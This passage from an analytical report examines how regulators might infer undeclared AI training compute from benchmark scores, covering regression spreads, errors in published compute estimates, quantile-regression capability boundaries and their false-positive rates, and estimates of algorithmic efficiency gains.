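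The spread between developers, 0.44, is less certain than the spread within them, 0.63. It is calculated from ten estimated developer effects, and three of these, for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have standard errors of around 0.7 log-odds, twice the standard deviation of all ten. Those three estimates lie near the middle, so leaving them out would raise the spread between developers to 0.52 and the total to 0.82. On the other hand, errors in the estimated effects make developers look more different than they are. Neither correction changes the total very much, because variation within developers accounts for most of it.

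### The slope depends on scale

Using a single slope for all models may be the weakest part of the conversion. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from the named developers at the median compute and fitted each half separately. A tenfold increase in compute added 1.096 log-odds among the smaller models but only 0.467 among the larger ones. The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

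With a flatter slope, the same lead in score corresponds to much more compute:

| Residual (log-odds) | Smaller models (slope 1.096) | All 809 models (slope 0.789) | Larger models (slope 0.467) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 times | 4.3 times | 12 times |
| 0.81 (the invented model) | 5.5 times | 10.6 times | 55 times |

A tenfold threshold would therefore flag the invented model under the second and third slopes but not the first, although its score is the same in all three cases. It would also flag a large model for a lead of only 0.47 log-odds, the difference between scoring 50% and 61%.

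The spread changes with the slope. If models differ by the same amount in log-odds at every scale, a total spread of 0.77 for the whole sample becomes 0.55 among the smaller models and 1.30 among the larger ones, which are the models that compute rules are meant for. A regulator that used 0.77 for the larger models would then raise more false alarms than it expected.

The flatter slope has several possible explanations. Extra compute may actually improve capability less at large scale. Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also hold scores below 100% and flatten the top of the curve, which better tests would fix. Or the compute figures for the largest models may be too high, which would stretch the data sideways and make the slope look flatter than it is. There is good evidence for this last explanation.

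### Errors in the compute figures

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues took estimates from *Models Table*, a list on the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The 16 include the study's top scorer, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with estimated training compute of about 4×10^27 FLOP (10^27.6). *Models Table* currently lists 5.4 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5. If the study used that count, its compute figure implies about 120 trillion training tokens.

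Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second per chip, that comes to between 1.2×10^26 and 5.7×10^26 FLOP, and the study's figure is 7 to 32 times higher.

The discrepancy could help explain why Mertens and colleagues found GPT-4.5 surprisingly inefficient. GPT-4.5 did 1.3 log-odds worse relative to OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's, a gap equivalent to a 44-fold cut in compute. Overstating GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of 7 to 32 would by itself produce a shortfall of 0.67 to 1.19 log-odds, between half and nine-tenths of the total. An overstatement of that size would also mean that frontier compute grew between 160-fold and 720-fold, rather than nearly 5,000-fold.

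Epoch AI gives an even lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4×10^25 FLOP, in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. But it inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so using it to test how scores relate to compute would be circular. In *Estimation*, its database documentation, Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from any analysis of that relationship.

Another error affects mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Models Table* lists their total parameters instead of the active ones. The study puts DeepSeek V3 at 10^25.8, or 6.3×10^25 FLOP, about six times the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same peak speed. At 40% of that speed, a run of that size would have taken nearly two and a half years, or more than 14 months at the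 doubled speed that 8-bit arithmetic allows. The study probably counted all of the roughly 685 billion parameters, while DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion for each token. That would overstate its compute roughly 18-fold and may partly explain why DeepSeek has the lowest developer effect of the ten.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 closed models and found the same general pattern. This removes the guesses about closed models, but DeepSeek V3 stays in the data with the same compute figure as before.

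### What such errors do to the spread

Hardware-based and parameter-based estimates of a model's training compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average and can differ by a factor of two, according to Erben and colleagues. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by 90% intervals. "Confident" entries should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. These intervals correspond to standard deviations of 0.30, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude. The standard deviation for "likely" entries is therefore nearly as large as the entire 0.63 spread within developers. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry.

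Random errors in compute distort a regression in two ways. They scatter the models sideways, which makes models of supposedly equal compute look more different than they are. They also flatten the slope, because some of the models with the highest recorded compute are there only by mistake and score lower than their position suggests. Dividing by a slope that is too flat then inflates every compute-equivalent. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors and S is the standard deviation of the recorded values, both in orders of magnitude, then

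measured slope = λ × true slope, with λ = 1 − σ²/S²

(true spread)² = λ² × (apparent spread)² − λσ²

The study doesn't report S, but its 95th-percentile model used 1,321 times as much compute as its 5th-percentile model. If the logarithm of compute follows a bell curve, S is about 0.95. The table assumes that this value also holds for the named developers and that the errors are unrelated to a model's quality.

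| Typical error in compute (one standard deviation) | True slope behind a measured 0.79 | True spread behind an apparent 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Factor of 2 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Factor of 3 | 1.06 | 0.23 |

The last row is hard to believe for the sample as a whole because it would leave very little real difference between models, and controlled experiments have produced more than tenfold differences from the choice of training text alone. Most models in the study are open, with published parameter and token counts, so typical errors seem more likely to be less than a factor of two. Errors of a factor of two would reduce the total spread, including developer differences, from 0.77 to a little over 0.6.

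A reporting rule would remove part of this error. A regulator with declarations from OpenAI wouldn't need a website's guess about GPT-4.5, and it could require developers to use active parameters. Legitimate counting methods would still give different numbers, and a developer free to choose could pick whichever gave the lower one. A regulator could reduce this variation by prescribing one method.

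### Fine-tuned copies and missing models

The 809 models come from far fewer separate training runs. Hugging Face's leaderboard contains many fine-tuned versions of popular models, and Mertens and colleagues assigned each version the token count of its base model. They identified token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 leaderboard entries, an average of more than 3.5 each.

Versions of the same base model share its training text, architecture and whatever luck its developer had, so counting them separately makes the estimates look more precise than they are. If the 122 models from the named developers carry only as much information as 61 independent ones, the 95% interval for the spread within developers widens to about 0.49 to 0.77.

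The copies may also bias the spread, in either direction. Many fine-tuned versions score close to their base, which would narrow the spread. Others were trained heavily on the test's format or for a specialism that lowers their scores elsewhere, which would widen it. All the versions of one base have practically the same compute, so any difference among them comes from what happened after the main training run. Fitting the regression to one model per base would separate this variation from the variation between bases.

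The spread of 0.63 also covers only the ten named developers. A rough figure for all 809 models follows from the variance shares. If compute explains 32% of the variation, individual differences make up 47%, and compute is unrelated to the other two factors, then the spread is

0.95 × √(0.474 / 0.32) = 1.15

The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles would then be nearly 900-fold. The assumption that the factors are unrelated is doubtful, so the true figure could be far from 1.15. But a wider spread among small developers is easy to believe, because some train carelessly and some publish a specialised version of another company's model. A regulator using 0.77 assumes that the models it examines resemble those of large, competent companies. That is reasonable near the EU's threshold, where training is expensive, but less so for a treaty with a much lower limit.

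Reasoning models are the more serious omission today. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because the data don't record how much compute a model uses to answer a question. Putting the ten back left the split of variance unchanged, but ten models among more than 800 could hardly have changed it. Reasoning models matter much more in newer data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that every model that raised the frontier of capability after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The 0.77 therefore describes an older generation of models than the one leading developers now build. Differences in reasoning training and thinking time can only add to the variation, unless a regulator tests all models with the same thinking budget and fits a separate baseline for reasoning models.

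### Other regressions

Earlier work found a tighter relationship between compute and scores because it compared more similar models. Within the single-recipe families that Ruan and colleagues studied in 2024, the logarithm of compute explained more than 90% of the variation in general capability. A developer changes recipes from year to year and from product to product, so its models can be 41-fold apart even though each family lies close to its own trend line. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* shows that, across families, base models with more compute sometimes score below smaller ones.

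Knowing more about a model's design makes its capability a little easier to predict. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) covers 92 openly available base models and compares predictions from parameters and tokens alone with predictions that also use design features, such as the share of code in the training text. The extra features improved the predictions by 3% to 28%. If the spread shrank by the same percentages, it would fall from 0.77 to between 0.75 and 0.55. The regulator would have to ask developers for those details, and a developer willing to lie about compute might also give false answers about design.

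Ho and colleagues took a different approach to measuring capability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, by assuming that a model's score on any test depends on the distance between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. Only then did they relate capability to compute:

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

Ho and colleagues estimated the slope k within three families of four Meta models each, and got 0.18 for the original LLaMA, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. A lead of 0.3 on their scale, about the distance from GPT-4o mini to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, therefore corresponds to 4.5 times the compute by the Llama 2 slope and 12 times by the Llama 3.1 slope. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest family had the flattest slope. Mertens and colleagues found the same kind of instability with different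 data and a different measure of capability. Meta published the size and token counts of these models, so bad guesses about closed models' compute can't fully explain the flatter slope at large scale.

Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models when estimating the frontier trend, because a student model's training compute leaves out much of what went into it. That makes sense for measuring progress, but a regulator can't do the same, since it often won't know which models are distilled, and an undeclared teacher is one of the things it is looking for.

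A combined scale removes one source of false positives, which is that models have specialities. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. That figure probably overstates the agreement, because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, which almost any test would rank correctly. Epoch AI now publishes a combined index that requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The spread on such an index should be narrower than on MMLU-Pro alone.

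Epoch AI's own test of inferring compute from scores indicates roughly how much narrower the spread is. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.43 orders of magnitude if the errors are normally distributed on a log scale.

| Models and benchmark | Differences between developers | Spread (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: a few efficient models, median of many benchmarks | included | 0.43 |
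| Mertens and colleagues: ten named developers, MMLU-Pro | removed | 0.63 |
| The same models and benchmark | included | 0.77 |
| Mertens and colleagues: ten named developers, MATH Level 5 | removed | 0.89 |
| Mertens and colleagues: all 809 models, MMLU-Pro (rough) | removed | 1.15 |

The lowest figure comes from models that Epoch AI already selected for efficiency, so a regulator shouldn't expect to match it on unscreened models. A regulator can still reduce part of the gap between 0.43 and 0.77, because that part comes from relying on one benchmark and from poor compute figures. The flat slope among the largest models works in the other direction, and better records would remove only the part caused by overstated compute.

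## Estimates of the highest score reached at each level of compute

The spread of 0.77 describes how far models typically lie from the average, but a threshold concerns only the few models far above the average, and a bell curve may describe those badly. The alternative is to estimate the capability boundary directly. This is the score that only a small fixed share of models, such as 2%, exceed at a given level of training compute. Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Sham Kakade, of Harvard and Stanford, estimated such boundaries for six benchmarks in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026). On four of the benchmarks, fewer than 1% of newer models scored above the boundary fitted to older ones, but nearly 5% did on a set of mathematics problems.

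### Why use the upper edge

A boundary at the 98th percentile has a false-positive rate of 2%, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that new models resemble the old ones and every developer declares its compute correctly. The regulator can apply it without converting scores into compute. The experimental and specialised models on public leaderboards also distort the estimate less, because the 98th percentile depends on how many of them there are but not on how badly they score.

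The highest score ever reached would be a simpler limit, but it would rise as developers trained more models, even if their methods didn't improve. Assuming a bell curve with a spread of 0.77, the best of 20 models trained with equal compute will typically perform like an average model with 27 times as much compute, and the best of 200 like one with 130 times as much.

A single unusual model can also set the record. Benchmaxx, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, scored 83% on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best version of the same base model scored 36%. On MATH Level 5, Benchmaxx scored 48% and the runner-up 8%. Hanlin Zhang's team did not investigate the cause, but noted that isolated spikes like this can come from leaked test questions or training aimed at one benchmark. A threshold set at the record would have let every later model with that much compute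 score up to 83% on BBH without raising suspicion.

A boundary shows how often honest developers would trigger the alarm but, unlike an average, not how much undeclared compute it would take to trigger it. To work that out, the regulator still needs the middle of the distribution and the slope.

### Fitting the boundary

Ordinary regression penalises a model above the curve as much as one equally far below it, so the curve passes through the middle of the data. Quantile regression uses an unequal penalty, the pinball loss. If y is a model's score, q is the boundary at its level of compute, and r = y − q, then

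pinball loss = max( τr, (τ − 1)r )

where τ is the share of models that should lie at or below the boundary. With τ set to 0.98, a model one point above the boundary adds 0.98 to the total loss and a model one point below adds only 0.02. The fitting procedure looks for the curve with the smallest total, so it works hard to get above the best models and almost ignores the poor ones.

To see why this gives the 98th percentile, suppose that 100 models have the same compute and that five of them lie more than a point above the boundary. Raising the boundary by one point removes 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 from the total and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the fit improves. If only one model lies above, raising the boundary removes 0.98 and adds 1.98, so the fit worsens. The two amounts are equal, at 1.96, when two models lie above the boundary and 98 lie below it.

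Hanlin Zhang's team used a smoothed version, which is easier for a computer to minimise:

smoothed loss = ln(1 + e^(50r)) / 50 + (τ − 1)r

Here r is a fraction, so one percentage point is 0.01. The smoothing puts the boundary above the true 98th percentile, which matters for an alarm. This happens because a model five points below the boundary still counts as about 8% of a model above it, and the curve is placed where these partial counts add up to 2% of all models.

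In an unsigned reanalysis hosted on Hugging Face, the nominal 98% boundary covered 99.4% of the models used to fit it, averaged over the six benchmarks (*Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression*). The alarm would therefore start out flagging about 0.6% of models rather than 2%. The analyst reran the team's released code and also rebuilt the method from the published equations, and both versions reproduced the published results (*Executive summary*).

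### The data and the curve

The study uses about 5,000 existing sets of benchmark results and more than 2,000 that the team collected, for models from 2022 to 2026. Most of the existing results come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Mertens and colleagues also used. The released leaderboard data cover 4,576 models, and 3,663 of them have the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute. Both studies assign a fine-tuned model the compute of its base model, so this boundary includes any gains from post-training.

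For each benchmark, the boundary is an S-curve:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

The variable z is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The curve rises from a floor of y₀ by a total of L. The tail of the formula has two more parameters: a sets where the rise happens, and β sets how steep it is. The team didn't allow β to be negative, so the boundary never falls as compute rises.

They compared this S-curve with three alternatives by fitting each to one period and testing it on the next. They measured calibration error, the gap between 98% and the share of models that lay at or below the boundary, averaged over ranges of compute. The error was 3.6 percentage points for a single limit regardless of compute, 2.8 for a separate limit for each range of compute, 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 2.2 for the S-curve. *Post-training capability boundaries are modeled as sigmoid functions of log10(FLOPs)*,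 another page of the reanalysis, treats the two curves as nearly tied.

The S-curve's average error of 2.2 points is large for an alarm that should flag 2% of models, since a boundary that flagged no models would be off by only 2 points. For the average error to exceed 2 points, the alarm must have flagged more than 4% of models in at least some ranges of compute.

### Scores at 10^24 FLOP

Hugging Face chose the six benchmarks to cover different skills (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*). The table gives the boundary for each benchmark at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The medians come from *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy*, a page of the reanalysis that repeats the fit with τ = 0.50.

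| Benchmark | Median score | 98% boundary | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 53.8% | 82.8% | 29.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 55.1% | 70.0% | 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 40.8% | 56.3% | 15.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 20.6% | 53.9% | 33.3 |
| MuSR (long puzzles, such as murder mysteries) | 42.0% | 53.5% | 11.5 |
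| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.5% | 42.4% | 10.9 |

The gaps are widest on IFEval and MATH Level 5, where models with equal compute differ most.

After correction for guessing, the MMLU-Pro gap is 0.71 in log-odds. Log-odds rise by 0.79 with each tenfold increase in compute, so the gap is equivalent to a factor of about eight in compute. A developer of median skill that declared 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to use about 8 × 10^24 FLOP before its model crossed the boundary.

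This eightfold lead is much smaller than the 38-fold lead at the 98th percentile of a bell curve with a spread of 0.77. Part of the difference may come from the slope. Mertens and colleagues found a flatter slope among larger models, and with that slope the same score gap corresponds to a factor of 33. The leaderboard models are also more alike than models from independent developers, because so many are versions of the same few base models. A regulator shouldn't rely on the eightfold figure when checking a large company with its own data and methods.

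### How often newer models exceeded the boundary

To test whether a boundary holds for later models, Hanlin Zhang's team divided the leaderboard models into four periods, ending in June 2024, September 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and checked it against the next, using only levels of compute that occurred in both. This is close to what a regulator would do, which is to set a limit from models it already knows and apply it to later releases.

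The result is a coverage error, the share of new models at or below the boundary minus 98%. An alarm would have flagged a share of new models equal to 2% minus this error. The team shows its errors for each benchmark only in charts, but the reanalysis gives the numbers in *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*.

| Benchmark | Flagged, July–Sept 2024 | Flagged, Oct–Dec 2024 | Flagged, Jan–March 2025 | All three periods |
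|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| MuSR | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| BBH | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| IFEval | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| MATH Level 5 | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

The compute figures come from published parameter and token counts. If those counts are correct, every flag in the table is a false positive. A regulator using GPQA would have investigated about four of every 1,000 honest models, and a regulator using MATH Level 5 about 48, although both had set a nominal false-positive rate of 2%.

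On IFEval, the overall share of models above the boundary is close to the target only because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The boundary from the first period was far too low for the models that came next, while by early 2025 almost no model exceeded the latest boundary. On MATH Level 5, the share was above 2% every time.

On the other four benchmarks, fewer models exceeded the boundary than intended, mainly because the smoothing had set the boundary too high. When the reanalysis assigned models to periods at random, which removes any effect of time, the reported averages imply that about 0.3% of models exceeded the boundary on these four benchmarks, compared with about 0.6% when the periods were in their true order. So even these stable benchmarks drifted a little in nine months, and a regulator that set the boundary at the exact 98th percentile would have less room for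 this drift.

Hanlin Zhang's team also tested about 2,400 models that had never been on the leaderboard. These were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and included members of Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. The best scores mostly stayed below the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

### Why the choice of benchmark decides the error rate

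The team also estimated the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in the combined data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A threshold based on the early MATH Level 5 boundary would eventually have flagged almost any competent small model.

These figures overstate the change at a fixed level of compute, because developers now train small models on much more text. Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 14B on about 18 trillion, so the newer model used about ten times the compute at nearly the same size. Some of the rise on both benchmarks would therefore be expected even if the boundary had not moved. The period-by-period test does hold compute fixed, so the repeated excess it found on MATH Level 5 is better evidence that the boundary moved.

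In the newly tested models, the mathematics boundary rose among those trained with a lot of compute and hardly at all among those trained with little. The false positives would therefore fall mostly on the models that compute rules cover.

Post-training helps to explain which benchmarks are unstable. Base models already score fairly close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR, so post-training can add little. They score far below it on IFEval and MATH Level 5, where a better post-training method could raise scores without any change in the base model's compute. A regulator could therefore screen benchmarks in advance by comparing base models with their best post-trained versions and rejecting any test with a large gap.

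The leaderboard's scoring method may matter as much as the subject. Models write out their own answers only on IFEval and MATH Level 5. The other four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, scored by which listed option the model assigns the highest probability, so the model can't reason at length first. That may be why GPQA looks so stable. OpenAI's o1, which could reason before answering, scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on a subset of the GPQA questions. If a regulator tested reasoning models in the usual way, with time to reason, the science boundary might move much like the mathematics one. The multiple-choice format avoids the false positives this would cause, but it would also hide most of the gain from an undeclared run of reasoning training.

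A benchmark should detect undeclared compute as well as produce few false positives. According to Hugging Face, most models scored close to random guessing on GPQA when the leaderboard launched, and few did better than guessing on MuSR. Tests that hard produce few false positives, but they also detect little undeclared compute. Of the four stable benchmarks, MMLU-Pro is the best choice because larger models keep a clear advantage on it. Hanlin Zhang's team found that among frontier models, many of them closed, scores on GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, while scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not. A mathematics test would therefore give a regulator the most false positives and, at the frontier, hardly any information about compute.

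No benchmark stays suitable for long. By the third of the four periods that the team examined, more compute brought little or no improvement on the older tests in the first version of the leaderboard, except on MMLU. Hugging Face replaced those tests partly because some developers' fine-tuning data included questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. It restricts access to the GPQA questions to reduce the risk that they also end up in training data.

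A change in marking can look like a gain in capability. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how, in February 2025, the company re-scored all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard because its old software had rejected some correct mathematics answers over their formatting. According to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, the average mathematics score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A regulator that marked new models with the corrected software but kept its old boundary would have flagged some of them only because the marking had improved.

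Refitting the boundary often would limit the errors these changes cause. Hanlin Zhang's team developed a method for choosing the most informative models to test, which recovers nearly the same boundary at about 20% of the full evaluation cost, or 5% on GPQA and MuSR. But a regulator that refits with every new release risks treating undeclared training as ordinary progress. If a developer understates the compute used for several models and nobody checks, those models' scores raise the boundary used to judge the next one.

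### Many versions of a few models

Fine-tuned copies make these flagged shares, too, look more precise than they are. At least 633 of the leaderboard entries are copies of one model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and five base models account for more than a third of all entries. If one base model is unusually good at mathematics, dozens of its copies may cross the boundary together, and a single training run will then sharply raise the false-positive rate.

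The reanalysis puts the probability of the excess on MATH Level 5 arising by chance at about 2 in 10^18, with the caveat that this treats every model as independent. The direction of the result is more reliable than that number because it was the same in all three tests. The differences among the four stable benchmarks mean very little. GPQA's 0.4% is at most 13 models. Even with 100 fully independent models and a true rate of 2%, the number flagged would usually be between zero and five.

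A regulator would also care about the rate for main releases alone, because it investigates developers and their main releases, not every hobbyist's version of a downloaded model. Finding that rate would require refitting the boundary with one entry per base model, which would leave far fewer points for estimating a 98th percentile.

### Few models near the legal thresholds

Nearly all the models used to estimate these error rates are open. The companies with the most compute keep their best models closed, and their data and post-training may be better than those of any model on the leaderboard. If so, the true boundary for those companies is higher than the estimate, and an alarm would flag them more often than the table indicates.

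The leaderboard data stop at about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and are sparse well below that. Across all four periods, only four base models with at least 70 billion parameters had ten or more versions in any one period, for a total of 102 entries. In early 2025 the only one was Llama 2 70B, an old model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2.5 14B used the most compute of any base model with at least ten versions in that period, about 1.6×10^24 FLOP, or roughly a sixth of the EU's threshold.

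Hanlin Zhang's team tested each boundary only at levels of compute that it had already covered. This is sound statistical practice, but the most important case for a regulator is a company's new flagship, which often uses more compute than any earlier model with published figures. The regulator would then have to extend the curve beyond its data. The height at which an S-curve levels off is estimated from the few largest models available, and if that estimate is too low, the alarm will flag the next flagship even if its developer declares the compute accurately.

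## How gains in efficiency make a baseline out of date

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model released in December 2025, took about a fifth as much, 4.2×10^24 FLOP. Yet it scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of results on many benchmarks, while GPT-4 scores 126. All four figures are estimates by Epoch AI. A baseline that passed through GPT-4 and rose with compute would imply that DeepSeek-V3.2 had used at least five times as much compute as it did. A regulator using that baseline would have suspected undeclared training, although improvements in methods over the nearly three years between the two releases could explain the higher score.

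Better methods raise the score a model can reach with a given amount of compute. If they make training three times as efficient over a year, an average new model performs like an average year-old model trained with three times as much compute. Measured against the old baseline, the new model's residual is log₁₀(3), or 0.48 orders of magnitude, before counting ordinary variation between models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that legal compute thresholds must fall as efficiency rises, quotes estimates of the yearly efficiency gain ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold. The range is so wide partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things.

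### The average gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate. They collected more than 200 results from models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, and fitted a formula in which prediction error falls with model size, training data and time. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14), so efficiency rose nearly threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

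That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the estimate's lead author, acknowledged Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower.

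Mertens and colleagues measured the efficiency gain on MMLU-Pro instead of on prediction error. They found a 7.5-fold gain between two periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5 times a year. But all of the measured improvement came between the first period and the second. The period effect was 0.702 log-odds for models from the second period (October 2023 to June 2024) and 0.692 for those from the third (July 2024 to March 2025).

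Training on test-style questions may explain part of that jump, which came around the time developers began to describe such training. If so, a regulator that fine-tuned all models identically would see its baseline move more slowly.

Two rougher figures are close to these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a price-based estimate that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond with open models fell 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). This is only indirect evidence about training, because it describes the cost of running models.

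### The Rosetta Stone method

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, which makes it hard to follow progress for longer. The combined scale in the *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues avoids this problem. It rests on one formula:

score = σ( α · (C − D) )

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible, and it uses no information about compute or release dates.

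The method can compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both tests, so it needs several results for each model. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the method sets both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to newer data and rescales the scores to more convenient numbers.

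To measure efficiency, Ho and colleagues returned to the line capability = k · ln(compute) + b. They took k as 0.168, the average of the three Meta families, and calculated b for every other model from its capability and compute. A higher b means better methods. Among models that set capability records, b rose by 0.297 a year:

yearly gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated efficiency gain is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 slope gives a 4-fold gain per year and the Llama 3.1 slope gives a 20-fold gain, and the confidence intervals for the three model families together run from 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models at once gives a 2.7-fold gain, which is probably too low because this method attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives a 20-fold gain.

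Much of this uncertainty comes from converting capability into compute. In capability units, the three families give yearly gains of 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40, which are much closer together than the same gains converted to compute. A regulator could therefore keep its baseline and correct it for time in units of score or capability, and convert a residual to compute only at the end.

Ho and colleagues also measured the gain at fixed compute directly. They started with a model that was at the frontier when it came out, then took all later models trained with between 1/√2 and √2 times as much compute. They kept those that set a new capability record for the group, and fitted a line if there were at least three. The band is about as narrow as it can usefully be, because the two ways of counting a model's compute differ by a factor of roughly √2 on average.

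Across 19 levels of compute, the median gain was 0.4 capability units a year, which is about what using 11 times the compute would add at a k of 0.168. This comparison is the closest to the one a regulator would make, because it holds compute nearly constant and measures the rise in scores without assuming a slope. But it tracks the best model in each group, and the groups contain only 3 to 10 models. Between about 10^24.75 and 10^25.45 FLOP, a range that includes the EU's threshold, the yearly gain varied from 0.2 to 0.8 units. Ho and colleagues trust their main estimate more than this one.

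### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates describe how quickly developers reproduce a capability that already exists. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The compute required fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 in an average that gave more weight to levels with better data. Taking other evidence into account, he forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

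Readers of the post objected that the results were too unstable to support a precise rate. The yearly fall was 2-fold at one score level and nearly 30,000-fold at another, and no line rested on more than eight models. Because the method always selects the model with the least compute, one compute figure that is far too low can determine a whole line. One critic also argued that the lines started from models that used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which later developers could easily improve on. Scher reran the analysis without them. The weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 times a year, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections still apply, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and many of them use more compute when answering. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix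 and found a median of about 10 times a year, with results ranging from 2 to 400.

Even with perfect data, followers would catch up faster than the field progresses on average, because they can distil the leader's model or copy its published methods. The lowest compute on record also tends to fall as more models are trained. With a spread of 0.77, going from 20 models to 200 would cut it almost fivefold, even if nobody's methods improved.

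In Mertens and colleagues' data, the least compute that any of the ten named developers used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Progress shared by all developers contributed 0.7 log-odds to the gain in efficiency, and the switch to a more efficient developer contributed 0.8. The compute figure for Minitron leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that Nvidia cut down and distilled to make it. When small developers are included, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold.

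A regulator shouldn't use a catch-up rate to update a baseline fitted to average models, because the rate would move the baseline too far and the regulator would miss undeclared training. The catch-up rate is more relevant to an unusually efficient follower, whose large residual may come from distillation.

### Gains that depend on scale

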